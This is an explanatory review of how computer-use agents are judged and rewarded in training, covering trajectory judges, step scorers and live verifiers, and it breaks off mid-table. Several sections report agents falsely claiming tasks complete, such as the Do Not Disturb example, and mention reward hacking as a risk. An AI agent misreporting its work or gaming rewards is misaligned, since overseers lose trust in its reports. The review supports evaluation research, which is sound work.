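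Song and colleagues trained ExeVRM on about 53,000 examples. Around 23,000 are attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks, labelled by OSWorld's own scripts. The other 30,000 come from AgentNet and ScaleCUA, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. To get negative examples from these collections, the team had GPT-5.2 write plausible instructions that the recordings did not fulfil and identify the step where each mismatch became clear. People then checked the results.

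A negative example of this kind shows a different task done competently, so it is quite different from a nearly correct attempt like B. Most of the real failures in the training data come from only 361 OSWorld tasks and were labeled by rules. The finished model judged 84.7% of test videos correctly.

### Writing criteria for each task

A judge can read the screen correctly and still apply the wrong standard. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add text at the top of a note but inserted it below the existing content. Other judges found the requested text and accepted the attempt. In another case, an agent had to set the line length to 50 in the code editor VS Code but entered the value in a related option. Judges that looked only for the value missed the mistake.

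Their system, AdaptRubric, sets out the criteria before judging. It assigns the instruction to one of eight task families, such as creating or editing something, deleting something, or sending a message. Each family has a fixed rubric with verification steps, common pitfalls and special rules. A model then adds up to two checks that follow from the wording of the instruction, or none if it finds no reliable ones. This limit reduces the risk that the model will invent requirements. For the alarm task, the model could add a check that the alarm repeats only from Monday to Friday.

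The judge receives these criteria with up to ten screenshots, including the first, the last and those around important actions such as submitting a form. In a test with one judge model, removing both the rubric and the added checks lowered F1 from 86.6% to 80.7%.

The rubrics came from 232 attempts at phone tasks in AndroidWorld and MobileWorld. The benchmarks' own evaluators labelled each attempt a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 then summarised what separated the successes from the failures and revised the rubrics where the rubrics' verdicts disagreed with the labels.

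Xiong and colleagues also used AdaptRubric as the reward for training MAI-UI-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent, on MobileWorld. The agent's success rate rose from 19.70% to 23.93%. It reached 23.08% with DigiRL's judge and 22.22% with either ZeroGUI or OS-Themis. MobileWorld has 117 tasks, so AdaptRubric's lead over DigiRL is about one task. All four judges helped, but the differences between them are too small to rank them. AdaptRubric also had an advantage because its rubrics drew on attempts at tasks from the same benchmark.

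### Training a judge to reject false successes

Sun and colleagues tried to correct judges' leniency by training OS-Shepherd, an open judge with versions of 9 and 35 billion parameters. Labelling the 1,019 attempts in their benchmark had taken people about 800 hours, so they used strong VLMs to label the much larger training set.

Majority votes among these models hardly improved accuracy, because the models tended to misjudge the same attempts. But a training set doesn't have to include every attempt, so Sun and colleagues discarded the doubtful ones. They kept an attempt only if nearly all the models, including all the strongest ones, gave the same verdict. About 85% of attempts passed this filter, which produced 96,600 training examples, each with a verdict and written reasoning.

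Agreement among the judges doesn't guarantee a correct label. If they all accept the same false report, the attempt enters the training data as a success. The filter also removes many of the borderline cases that a judge could learn the most from.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the retained reasoning and verdicts. In the second, Sun and colleagues looked for false successes that the model could judge correctly when given several tries, and used GRPO to reinforce the correct verdicts. After both stages, the smaller model caught 86.0% of the failures in their benchmark, up from 59.9%, though it also rejected more successes. Their tests on other benchmarks covered only the finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of the second stage.

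### SeekJudge: finding the evidence, then reading it

SeekJudge examines how a judge performs when it reads many screenshots at once. Wan and colleagues selected 123 attempts whose outcome was clear from a single screenshot. They always gave the judge that screenshot, along with varying numbers of others from the same attempt. F1 fell from 68 to 61 as the number of added screenshots grew. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the added screenshots mainly led the judge to accept more failed attempts. Noise images that took up the same amount of input did not lower F1, so input length was not the cause.

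This experiment used one judging method and one model with 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in stronger models. Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen and found no trend, while Xiong and colleagues found that giving ZeroGUI's judge ten screenshots instead of two raised its average F1 from 76.8% to 84.9%. Both results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues, who measured only the effect of the distractions that extra screenshots add. Extra screenshots also make it more likely that the judge sees the decisive one.

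SeekJudge therefore separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it. A single model with 9 billion parameters fills four roles, which Wan and colleagues call agents:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines of text.
- Ground identifies what each action hit, for example by turning "click 128, 453" into the name of the button at those coordinates.
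- Seek reads the resulting text timeline and decides whether it contains enough evidence. If not, it selects one screenshot and sends Analyze a question about it.
- Analyze answers the question from that screenshot alone.

Seek and Analyze can repeat this exchange for up to eight rounds. In attempt B, the timeline might show that the agent opened the repeat settings but not which days it selected. Seek could then choose the screenshot of the saved alarm and generate a question about which days are highlighted. Each of the four roles handles at most two screenshots at a time.

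### From scores to a single reward

Seek does not give a simple yes or no. It rates the attempt from 0 to 100 on seven scales:

- Goal infeasibility: how likely it is that the task is impossible in this environment, whatever the agent does.
- Goal ambiguity: how vague the instruction is.
- Exploration degree: how well the amount of exploration suited the task.
- Path redundancy: how much of the route was unnecessary.
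- Positive evidence reliability: how strong the evidence is that the agent succeeded.
- Negative evidence reliability: how strong the evidence is that it failed.
- Completion progress: how much of the goal the agent completed correctly.

An unverified claim of success does not count as positive evidence, which should help with attempt B. Seek also assigns each step to one of nine classes, and each class has a fixed score:

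| Step class | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes part of the goal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option where the choice requires knowledge of the application or its icons | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Belongs to a correct route but fits no other class | 0 |
| Off path | Takes a detour or follows a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
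| Missed correction | Continues despite a clear warning on the screen | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action to no purpose | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | Makes a mistake that affects a later step or the final result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Reports an incomplete task as complete, with no earlier wrong action to blame | −0.15 |

In B, selecting every day of the week is a wrong action. Because that mistake caused the failure, the agent's report of success does not also count as a false claim.

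For reinforcement learning, SeekJudge reduces all these ratings to one number:

reward = trajectory score + 2 × mean step score

Small decision trees turn the seven scales into a trajectory score between 0 and 1. The version for reinforcement learning leaves out infeasibility and ambiguity, because they describe the task and so can't distinguish between attempts in the same GRPO group.

The step scores have a limited effect. Suppose A and B each take six steps, and every step scores zero except saving the alarm in A (+0.15) and choosing the wrong days in B (−0.15). The second term is then +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B, so most of the difference in reward must come from the trajectory score. All the steps in an attempt still share one advantage, so the mistake in B gets the same advantage as B's other steps.

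### Where SeekJudge's labels came from

People scored only about 20 attempts to guide SeekJudge's training data. Wan and colleagues used these scores to tune the judging instructions, with the coding agent Claude Code examining errors and revising the wording. They separately tuned the instructions for asking questions, against descriptions that another coding agent, Codex, had written of about 1,000 attempts.

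Larger models then applied the finished instructions to recorded attempts at 10,905 tasks across phones, desktops and the web. DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as Seek, and Gemini 3.0 Flash filled the other three roles. Wan and colleagues saved every role's inputs and outputs and trained the 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the outputs (distillation). The training examples therefore contain the larger models' judgments, including any mistakes, although human scores shaped the instructions.

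The decision trees also needed labels. For reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues fitted them to about 1,000 attempts by untrained agents, which OSWorld's scripts had marked as successes or failures. SeekJudge therefore still depended partly on rules in the main experiments, where agents trained with it did slightly better on average than agents trained with the scripts. In one setting, Wan and colleagues instead used trees fitted to separate benchmark data, and the agent still outperformed the one trained with rules. Scripts had also labelled some of that data, but none of it came from the agent being trained.

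## The case for scoring each step with a model

SeekJudge rates individual steps but still gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Supporters of step scorers want each action to have its own reward. Even a trajectory judge that is always right about the whole attempt doesn't show which actions produced the result.

### What a single verdict leaves out

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that a final verdict doesn't identify: the action that caused a failure, the correct actions in a failed attempt, and the wasteful actions in a successful one. In the alarm task, attempt B's correct early steps are penalized along with the wrong days. An agent that opened the calendar by mistake, went back and then set the correct alarm would get full reward for every step, including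 the two wasted ones.

The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent picks a correct action 80% of the time and any wrong action ruins the attempt. On a ten-step task it succeeds about 11% of the time, and the average failed attempt contains almost eight correct actions. With GRPO groups of eight attempts, about 40% of groups contain no success, so the policy learns nothing from them. On a 20-step task, that share rises to 91%. If the agent instead proposes eight actions for one screen and a perfect scorer marks each one, about 83% of groups contain both right and wrong actions, however long the task is. The difference is smaller in practice because real agents can recover from many mistakes and developers can select tasks of suitable difficulty.

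A step scorer only has to estimate whether the proposed action advances the task, while an action-matching rule checks it against a reference action. The scorer can therefore give credit for opening the clock app through the search bar, and it can score actions from failed attempts.

A step reward can also supplement the final one. Hu and colleagues write the ideal combination as:

reward = (1 if the task is now complete, otherwise 0) + λ × step score

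The step score depends on the screen, the action and the goal, and λ sets its weight. Hu and colleagues warn that frequent rewards can encourage reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task.

### Right or wrong: PRO-CUA

The simplest step score is a verdict of 1 or 0 on a proposed action. He and colleagues use it in PRO-CUA, which alternates between browsing and training for ten rounds. Each round works as follows:

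1. The current policy attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with at most 20 steps per attempt. The system saves each screen together with the instruction and the history up to that point.
2. The system keeps only attempts in which the agent reported an answer, whether or not the answer was right. This removes attempts that got stuck on one page and produced many nearly identical screens.
3. For each saved screen, the policy proposes several new actions, none of which it executes.
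4. Software marks the target of each proposed action on the screenshot. A VLM then reads the marked screenshot, the instruction and the history, and gives the action a 1 or a 0.
5. GRPO compares the actions proposed for the same screen.

The policy therefore trains on the results of its own mistakes. Because the two stages are separate, the training hardware doesn't have to wait for web pages to load.

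The scorer is an off-the-shelf model with a prompt, so it needs no training labels. The prompt tells it to reject an action that hits the wrong target, depends on something that isn't on the screen, repeats or wastes a step, or brings the agent no closer to the goal.

In the alarm task, four actions were proposed on the home screen, and the action-matching rule penalised the search bar as much as the calendar. A scorer that accepts the search bar gives a 1 to the search bar and to each of the two taps on the clock icon, and a 0 to the calendar. The three useful actions then get about +0.58 each and the calendar gets −1.73, so training encourages both routes to the clock.

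However, the scorer's prompt also includes an instruction to reject an action if some alternative would have a strictly better outcome. Using the search bar takes more steps than tapping the icon, so a scorer that applies this instruction literally could reject it, as the rule did. The agents trained with PRO-CUA still mostly outperformed those that He and colleagues trained with an action-matching rule.

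### Scoring an action before its result is visible

PRO-CUA's scorer has to predict what each action will do, and is prompted to do so with a "mental rollout". This is easy for a button labelled "Save" but harder for an unfamiliar icon or a link that may lead to a login page, and the prediction can be wrong.

He and colleagues reply that the scorer doesn't need to be well calibrated, because GRPO only compares actions proposed for the same screen. As evidence, they trained agents with two scorers. GPT-5-mini accepted about half of the proposed actions and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B accepted more than 70%, but the agents' success rates were almost the same, at 36.8% and 36.6%. They also argue that training averages over many noisy scores, whereas a single mistake can ruin an attempt if the scorer chooses which action the agent executes.

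This reply only partly answers the objection. If a lenient scorer accepts every action on a screen, the agent only misses a chance to learn. But if two of four actions are right and the scorer also accepts a wrong one, the wrong action gets +0.58, the same as the right ones, and comparing it with the group doesn't correct the error. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors, but a scorer that always misidentifies the same icon will make the same mistake in every group. The experiment with two scorers also doesn't test the value of seeing the next screen, since neither scorer saw it.

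A model can also score the steps after the attempt is over. *StainFlow* (2026) scores each step from the full trajectory, because the evidence that an action was useful may only appear later. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) also starts from the executed trajectory. It groups actions that serve the same subgoal, scores both the groups and the individual actions, and uses these scores to adjust the GRPO advantage.

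Hindsight covers only actions the agent executed. To see the results of four actions taken from the same screen, developers would need four copies of the device in the same state, which is rarely possible on a live website.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, get around this by turning past actions into references. Their World State Model reads a whole attempt and marks each action as right, or as wrong because it led to failure or needless repetition. The policy then proposes new actions for the screens where it acted correctly, and a rule compares them with the action that the model approved:

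reward = type match + closeness

Type match is 1 if the two actions are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Closeness ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on distance for clicks, overlap for drags and similarity for typed text. A separate term in the training objective trains the policy not to repeat actions marked wrong.

SEAgent therefore needs no human demonstrations for new software, but it keeps the main weakness of action matching, since a valid alternative still scores lower than the reference. The 7-billion-parameter World State Model that produces its labels was also fine-tuned on a narrow dataset of about 860 GPT-4o judgments, all about attempts in the Chrome browser.

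### Human labels: GUI-Shepherd

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o's ability to label steps on a sample of 100. Its labels were 86% accurate with a basic prompt and 92% with a better one, while human annotators reached 98%. The team therefore had people label all 52,000 steps in their training set. Half the steps came from agents' attempts at AndroidWorld tasks, and half from screens in AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks that covers more apps. The annotators decided whether each action helped or hindered the task, and the team discarded any step they were unsure about.

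GPT-4o wrote the explanations that accompany the labels, and the scorer learned to produce an explanation before its verdict. GPT-4o's prompt included the correct action and an instruction never to mention having seen it. Some explanations may therefore depend on information the scorer won't have when it judges a new screen.

The reward for each step is a weighted sum:

step reward = w₁ × scorer's verdict + w₂ × format score

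Chen and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, an older method than GRPO that uses a second model, the value model, to predict future reward. At each step, PPO calculates how much better things went than predicted:

surprise = step reward + γ × predicted value of the next screen − predicted value of this screen

The advantage of an action is its own surprise plus the surprises at later steps, with less weight on more distant ones. The factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. An action that the scorer rejects can therefore get a negative advantage even in an attempt that succeeds.

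Because PPO adds up rewards over an attempt, rewarding every accepted step encourages the agent to take more steps. Twelve accepted actions can earn more reward than the five the task needs. PRO-CUA avoids this problem by comparing actions on each screen separately. GUI-Shepherd avoids it only if its scorer reliably rejects redundant steps.

### Progress: PROGRM

*PROGRM* (2025) avoids that incentive by rewarding the increase in estimated progress:

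reward at step t = progress at step t − progress at step t − k

Progress is the estimated share of the task that the agent has completed, from 0 to 1. The reward at each step is the change in progress from k steps earlier, and the main experiments used k = 1. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between final and initial progress. An agent that goes from 0.4 to 0.6, undoes its work and then repeats it gets +0.2, −0.2 and +0.2, so undoing and repeating the work adds nothing to its total reward. When the experimenters set k to 3, which credits each gain to several consecutive steps, the trained agent's success rate fell from 62% to 54%.

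The progress model reads the task, all previous actions and the current screen. It therefore sees the result of an action before the action gets its reward, unlike PRO-CUA's scorer. It is a language model with a small added network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its training loss for a label p and a prediction q is:

loss = −p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

For any given label, this is lowest when the prediction equals the label.

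The difficulty is finding the labels, because recordings don't show how much of a task is complete. One could label step 3 of 10 as 0.3, but this would credit useless steps and wouldn't work for failed attempts. PROGRM instead derives labels from what successful attempts have in common:

1. For each task, it collects the successful attempts and groups those that took similar routes.
2. In each group, it finds the longest sequence of actions that the attempts share in the same order, ignoring any other actions in between. This sequence is called a recipe.
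3. It matches a new attempt with the recipe that the attempt completes most fully. The matching actions are the key steps.
4. A key step that matches position n in a recipe of length L gets the label n/L. Any other step keeps the label of the key step before it.

Suppose the recipe for the alarm task is to open the clock app, add an alarm, enter 7:30, select Monday to Friday and save. If an attempt opens the clock app, taps the button for a new alarm and then gives up, it keeps a progress label of 0.4, so its two useful steps still earn credit. Attempt B is more troublesome:

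| Action in B | Position in the recipe | Progress label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the clock app | 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Adds an alarm | 2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Enters 7:30 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Selects every day | None | 0.6 | 0 |
| Saves | 5 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The decisive mistake brings no penalty, and saving the wrong alarm gets twice the reward of any earlier step. The formula labels a step by its position in the recipe, even if the attempt skipped an earlier key step. *PROGRM* describes real errors with a similar result. When an agent gave an article a thumbs-down instead of the requested thumbs-up, the model sometimes still gave the attempt a high score.

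Building PROGRM's recipes also requires knowing which attempts succeeded. A second version of PROGRM took its key steps from milestone rewards built into the test environment and estimated progress more accurately, but most software has no such milestones.

### Steps and outcomes in one model: UI-Genie-RM

In *UI-Genie*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, UI-Genie-RM, to score both steps and whole attempts by treating "task complete" as one more action. If the agent taps a button, the model judges whether the tap advances the task. If the agent declares the task complete, the model judges whether that is correct given everything the agent has done. In attempt B, it should accept the first few actions and reject the final declaration.

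The model reads the instruction, the current screenshot, the proposed action and the history. To save computation, it receives only the five most recent screenshots, with short text descriptions of earlier actions. The right action can depend on an earlier screen. When an agent has to copy a headline from a news app into a notes app, for example, the model can't judge the copied text from the notes app alone. Without the history, the model's F1 on steps fell from 79.6% to 61.3%.

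UI-Genie-RM outputs one of two labels, positive or negative, and its training objective is the same for steps and outcomes:

loss = −log(probability of the correct label), summed over all examples

Xiao and colleagues built a training set of 517,000 examples without new manual labels. About 458,000 came from existing recordings, in three ways:

- **Rule checks:** An agent proposed actions for recorded screens, and rules compared their type, position and text with the recorded actions.
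- **Corrupted attempts:** The team cut successful attempts short, replaced parts of them with actions from other tasks in the same app, or added unnecessary steps after the end.
- **Hard negatives:** The team kept wrong actions that an early version of the model had accepted.

The other 59,000 examples came from the agent's own attempts. In a successful attempt, every step counts as correct. In a failed one, the agent makes five new tries from each intermediate step, and the step counts as correct if any of them completes the task. This labels B's good steps as correct, but it probably does the same for the mistake. After selecting every day, an agent can still reopen the setting and choose Monday to Friday, so one of the five tries may well succeed. UI-Genie-RM also classifies the agent's attempts as successes or failures, so its errors can return as training labels.

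The scores guide a search rather than serving as rewards in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent proposes ten actions, and the system keeps only the five partial attempts with the highest total scores. The agent then learns to imitate the attempts that UI-Genie-RM classifies as successful. Xiao and colleagues ran three rounds on increasingly complex tasks and retrained the agent and UI-Genie-RM after each.

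### Judgment plus correction: MagicGUI-RMS

A policy can learn from a low score that an action was wrong, but not which action to take instead. Li and colleagues designed MagicGUI-RMS to supply that action, using two evaluators in sequence.

The domain-specific evaluator, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, takes as input the instruction, the screen, the history and the agent's proposed action. It outputs a verdict on the action and a reason. If it rejects the action, it also outputs a corrected action and an explanation of the change. For example, if the instruction is to set an alarm for weekdays and the agent is about to select every day, the correction should be to select Monday to Friday.

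The general-purpose evaluator is GPT-4o, without further training. It receives the same information along with everything the first evaluator produced. It decides whether the first verdict was right, whether the task is complete and which action is better:

chosen action = whichever of the proposed and corrected actions the general evaluator prefers

Li and colleagues give the example of an agent about to confirm its seats in a cinema app. The domain-specific evaluator approved the action because pressing the button was the natural next step on that screen. The general-purpose evaluator detected that the screening was on the wrong date.

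Their outputs feed two data loops:

- **Agent loop:** The chosen action becomes a training example for the agent to imitate.
- **Evaluator loop:** Cases in which the general-purpose evaluator overrules the domain-specific one become new training examples for the latter.

Li and colleagues ran both loops twice, with 2,154 attempts each time. The agent learns from corrected examples rather than a numerical reward, so the method is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to PRO-CUA. It also depends on GPT-4o being right when the two evaluators disagree.

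The domain-specific evaluator first learned from about 39,000 positive and 34,000 negative examples. The negative examples have three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** The team swaps the instruction for a related but incompatible one, or joins parts of different tasks. The agent's next action may look reasonable on the screen but doesn't fit the original task.
- **Moderate:** Another agent proposes an action with the wrong intention. If the intention is right and only the position is wrong, the team corrects the position and uses the action as a positive example.
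- **Hard:** The agent works from the correct instruction, but its action fails a rule that checks its type, position and text.

After this supervised stage, Li and colleagues trained the evaluator further with reinforcement learning. Its reward included +1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for accepting a wrong action and −0.2 for rejecting a right one. Accepting an action therefore has a higher expected reward than rejecting it only if the probability that the action is right exceeds about 56%. With equal penalties the threshold would be 50%, so the larger penalty for accepting wrong actions makes the evaluator only slightly stricter.

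### Rules as teachers

Many of the positive examples for MagicGUI-RMS are actions that passed the rule checks also used to produce its hard negatives. UI-Genie-RM learned partly from similar comparisons with recorded actions. In both systems, a learned model scores the agent instead of rules, but rules still label some of that model's training data.

Labelling steps by whether they match a recorded action can pass on the fault that step scorers are supposed to correct, which is rejecting valid alternatives. If the recorded action is a tap on the clock icon, a tap on the search bar becomes a negative example, and a scorer trained on enough such examples could learn to reject actions that would also work. Training on many tasks may teach it more generally which actions are useful, but a test set labelled by the same rules can't show whether it has. PRO-CUA and GUI-Shepherd avoid this source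 of error because their verdicts come from a general-purpose model and from people.

Li and colleagues also gave the domain-specific evaluator a description of the correct sequence of operations in an app, such as the steps for finding a charging station in a map app. This raised its accuracy on hard cases from 66.7% to 96.1%, but someone has to supply these descriptions and keep them up to date for each app.

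## The case for verifiers that inspect the live device

Trajectory judges and step scorers rely on a record of the agent's observations and actions, which sometimes doesn't show whether the task succeeded. Screenshots may not show whether a file was saved to disk, a shop accepted an order, or a setting stayed on after its window closed. In those cases, even a very capable judge can't reliably score the attempt from the record alone. A live verifier checks the result by opening the folder, order history or settings page after the attempt.

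Suppose an agent in the alarm task enters 7:30, selects Monday to Friday and taps "Save", but the clock app closes without storing the alarm. Every screenshot up to that point looks the same as in a successful attempt. A live verifier can reopen the app and find no new alarm. A state check would also detect the missing alarm, but a live verifier needs only the instruction to work out what to inspect.

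### How much the screen leaves out

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, sorted 321 attempts at desktop tasks by the evidence needed to judge them. An evaluator could typically judge only 40 from the screen. Another 192 required opening a file the agent had produced, and 89 depended on settings or other state not visible on the screen. The team emphasised tasks of the last two kinds, so the proportions don't describe ordinary computer use.

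Missing evidence can lead a judge to reject a correct result or accept a failure. In one example, an agent updated a spreadsheet through the command line, but the open window did not refresh, so a judge that saw only screenshots rejected the correct result. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that a judge could easily accept. An agent that had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode clicked the switch, the panel closed, and the agent reported success. The switch was still off, but the next screenshot showed only the desktop.

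The live verifier that Shi and colleagues built lists the conditions for success, then checks each one by running commands, reading files or operating the interface. With GPT-5.5, it judged 86.9% of the attempts correctly, compared with 78.5% when the same model saw only the first and last screenshots. Even 78.5% is high for a set with so few visible outcomes, probably because an attempt that looks successful often is successful. On 100 other tasks with human labels, the live verifier accepted none of the 71 failures but rejected 6 of the 29 successes.

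### ProRe: planned probes and compared claims

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, divide the work between a general-purpose model, called the reasoner, and an evaluator agent that specialises in operating phones:

1. The reasoner reads the instruction, works out what evidence would show that the task is complete, and writes a short probing task. For "Take one photo", the probing task is to find the latest photo in the gallery.
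2. After the original attempt ends, the evaluator agent carries out the probing task on the device.
3. The evaluator agent summarises both the original attempt and its own findings as short claims, each tied to particular steps.
4. The reasoner discards claims about changes that the evaluator agent made itself, compares the two sets and gives a verdict.

For attempt B, the first set might include the claim that the agent saved a weekday alarm, and the second might include the claim that the 7:30 alarm repeats every day. The contradiction shows that the attempt failed.

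This design assumes that looking up the result of a task is easier than doing the task. On AndroidWorld, V-Droid, the evaluator agent in most of the experiments, completed 66.7% of the probing tasks and 53.6% of the original tasks. Probing took 6.2 steps on average, compared with 14.7 for the original tasks. A third of the probes still failed, so the reasoner often has to rely on the record of the original attempt.

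On attempts by three phone agents, ProRe's average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that read only the record. Its average F1 was 83.0%, compared with 63.6%. Most of the F1 gain comes from one agent that succeeded in only 7.9% of its attempts, so a few verdicts can change the score a lot. On two other phone benchmarks, the accuracy gains were smaller, at 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points.

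Access to the device helped little unless the reasoner planned what the evaluator agent should look for. With a generic question in place of that planning, probing raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 89.5%. False successes fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of attempts, but wrongly rejected successes rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Planned probes raised accuracy to 91.4%, and comparing claims raised it to 93.1%. Dai and colleagues used the verdicts to choose among repeated attempts at a task and left reinforcement learning to future work.

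### VAGEN: reading first and probing if necessary

ProRe probes after every attempt, even if the record already settles the outcome. VAGEN, the system from Cui and colleagues, starts with the record. A model condenses the agent's text into a list of what it saw and did, leaving out its plans. A verifier agent then works through up to three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It reads the condensed list and looks at the final screenshot.
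2. If the outcome is unclear, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If the outcome is still unclear, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the interface.

In the Do Not Disturb case, the earlier screenshots did not clearly show whether the mode was on. On the live desktop, the verifier then detected a notification that the mode should have suppressed. It reopened the panel and found the switch off.

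Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other evaluators on OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run all of them. The table gives their accuracy against human labels:

| Evaluator | Attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that reads only the record | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

Live inspection and earlier screenshots both made VAGEN more accurate. On Claude's attempts, its accuracy measured against the benchmark's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5% without the live inspection tools, and to 80.5% without access to earlier screenshots.

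Training on 6,000 synthetic tasks with VAGEN as the reward raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%. Training with ProRe's rewards produced an agent that scored about 3.8 points lower than the VAGEN-trained one. Every reward in this comparison came from a learned evaluator, so the results don't show how either system compares with hand-written rules.

*SmartSnap* (2025) trains the agent itself to collect a small set of evidence while it works. This reduces the verifier's work, but it also lets the agent choose the evidence used to evaluate it. Cui and colleagues add that the agent has to learn to do the task and collect evidence together, so the method can't simply be added to an existing agent.

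### VeriCUA: learning what to check

ProRe and VAGEN rely on prompted models to choose what to inspect. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the CUA-Gym team) trained a model, the Judge, to make this choice. The Judge has versions of about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. It never operates the device itself, which is done by a separate GUI agent called the Probe. Training doesn't change the Probe, so any improvement comes from the Judge.

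Verification works as follows:

1. The Judge reads the instruction, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If all the checks are satisfied, the verdict is success. If any check is violated, the verdict is failure. In either case, verification ends.
3. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, which has up to 15 steps to find evidence. Its instructions forbid it to complete or repair the task.
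4. The Probe returns updated marks and supporting screenshots. The Judge reviews them and can request one more round.

A single violated check is enough to fail a task, so a good Judge looks for the quickest way to prove failure. For example, one task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as the Judge, requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained Judge instead requested a slide with missing notes, and one such slide was enough to prove failure.

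It also helps to tell the Probe where to look. To confirm that an agent had disabled a presentation setting, the trained Judge specified the menu that contained it, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. Given only the setting's name, the Probe searched for nine steps without finding it.

### Why each end state allows only one attempt

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO can't train the Judge because it would have to compare several verification attempts from the same end state. Developers can reset a task to its starting state, but the verifier starts from whatever state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, and identical screenshots can hide differences such as unsaved edits. Probing also changes the state, so a second verification attempt would start from a different one.

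They therefore calculate the advantage as GRPO does, but take the mean and standard deviation from a training batch of different end states.

A single attempt can't show whether the Judge would have reached the right verdict without probing. The reward schedule makes up for this by favouring correct verdicts that didn't need the Probe:

| Verdict | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
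| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the Judge has a probability p of being right without probing, an immediate verdict has an expected reward of 1.7p − 0.7. Probing has an expected reward of only 0.7 even if the Probe always reveals the answer, so an immediate verdict has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 82%. The reward schedule therefore reduces probing at the expense of some avoidable mistakes. It also applies the same penalty for accepting a failure as a success and for rejecting a real success.

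The limit of one attempt is practical and doesn't apply everywhere. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated system of the same name from Google and the University of Hong Kong, saves the end state of an Android emulator and restores it in about 15 seconds, so several verification attempts can start from the same state. Cui and colleagues warn that restoring desktop virtual machines this way is slow and takes a lot of storage.

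### What the Judge learned

Wang and colleagues first trained the Judge to imitate about 1,270 verification attempts by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, keeping only those with verdicts that matched OSWorld's scripts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 280 OSWorld tasks. Training did not include MobileWorld or WebArena-Verified. The table shows how often different Judges agreed with the benchmarks' executable checks.

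| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| GPT-5.4, with examples | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% | 68.72% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| 4 billion parameters, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
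| 1 billion parameters, trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |

The prompted Judges levelled off at an average of 68% to 70%, from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4. The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge beat GPT-5.4 prompted with examples by 5.36 points and used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens, depending on the benchmark. The token figures exclude the Judge's own tokens.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the verification strategy matters more than the size of the model. The averages make the support for this look stronger than it is. On OSWorld, prompted GPT-5.4 was 8 points better than the prompted 4-billion-parameter model and almost level with the trained one. It did much worse on MobileWorld and lost its advantage there. Size clearly mattered below 4 billion parameters, where the prompted 2- and 1-billion-parameter Judges averaged only 62.16% and 50.51%. The trained Judge's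 lead on phones and websites is still good evidence that its strategy transfers, although each of those test sets had only 100 attempts.

Imitation raised the 4-billion-parameter Judge's agreement on OSWorld from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning added the last 2.59 points. Without live evidence from the Probe, the trained Judge's agreement fell to 74.09%, though part of that drop may come from verdicts it left uncertain, which count as wrong. The Probe's size made little difference, and a 4-billion-parameter Probe did as well as the standard 35-billion-parameter one.

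### VeriCUA as a reward

Wang and colleagues then used different evaluators to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 OSWorld tasks, each involving a single application. They tested it on those tasks and on 74 others that involved several applications. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts:

| Source of reward | All 280 tasks | 74 held-out multi-application tasks |
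|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 43.93% | 17.57% |
| ZeroGUI | 45.36% | 20.27% |
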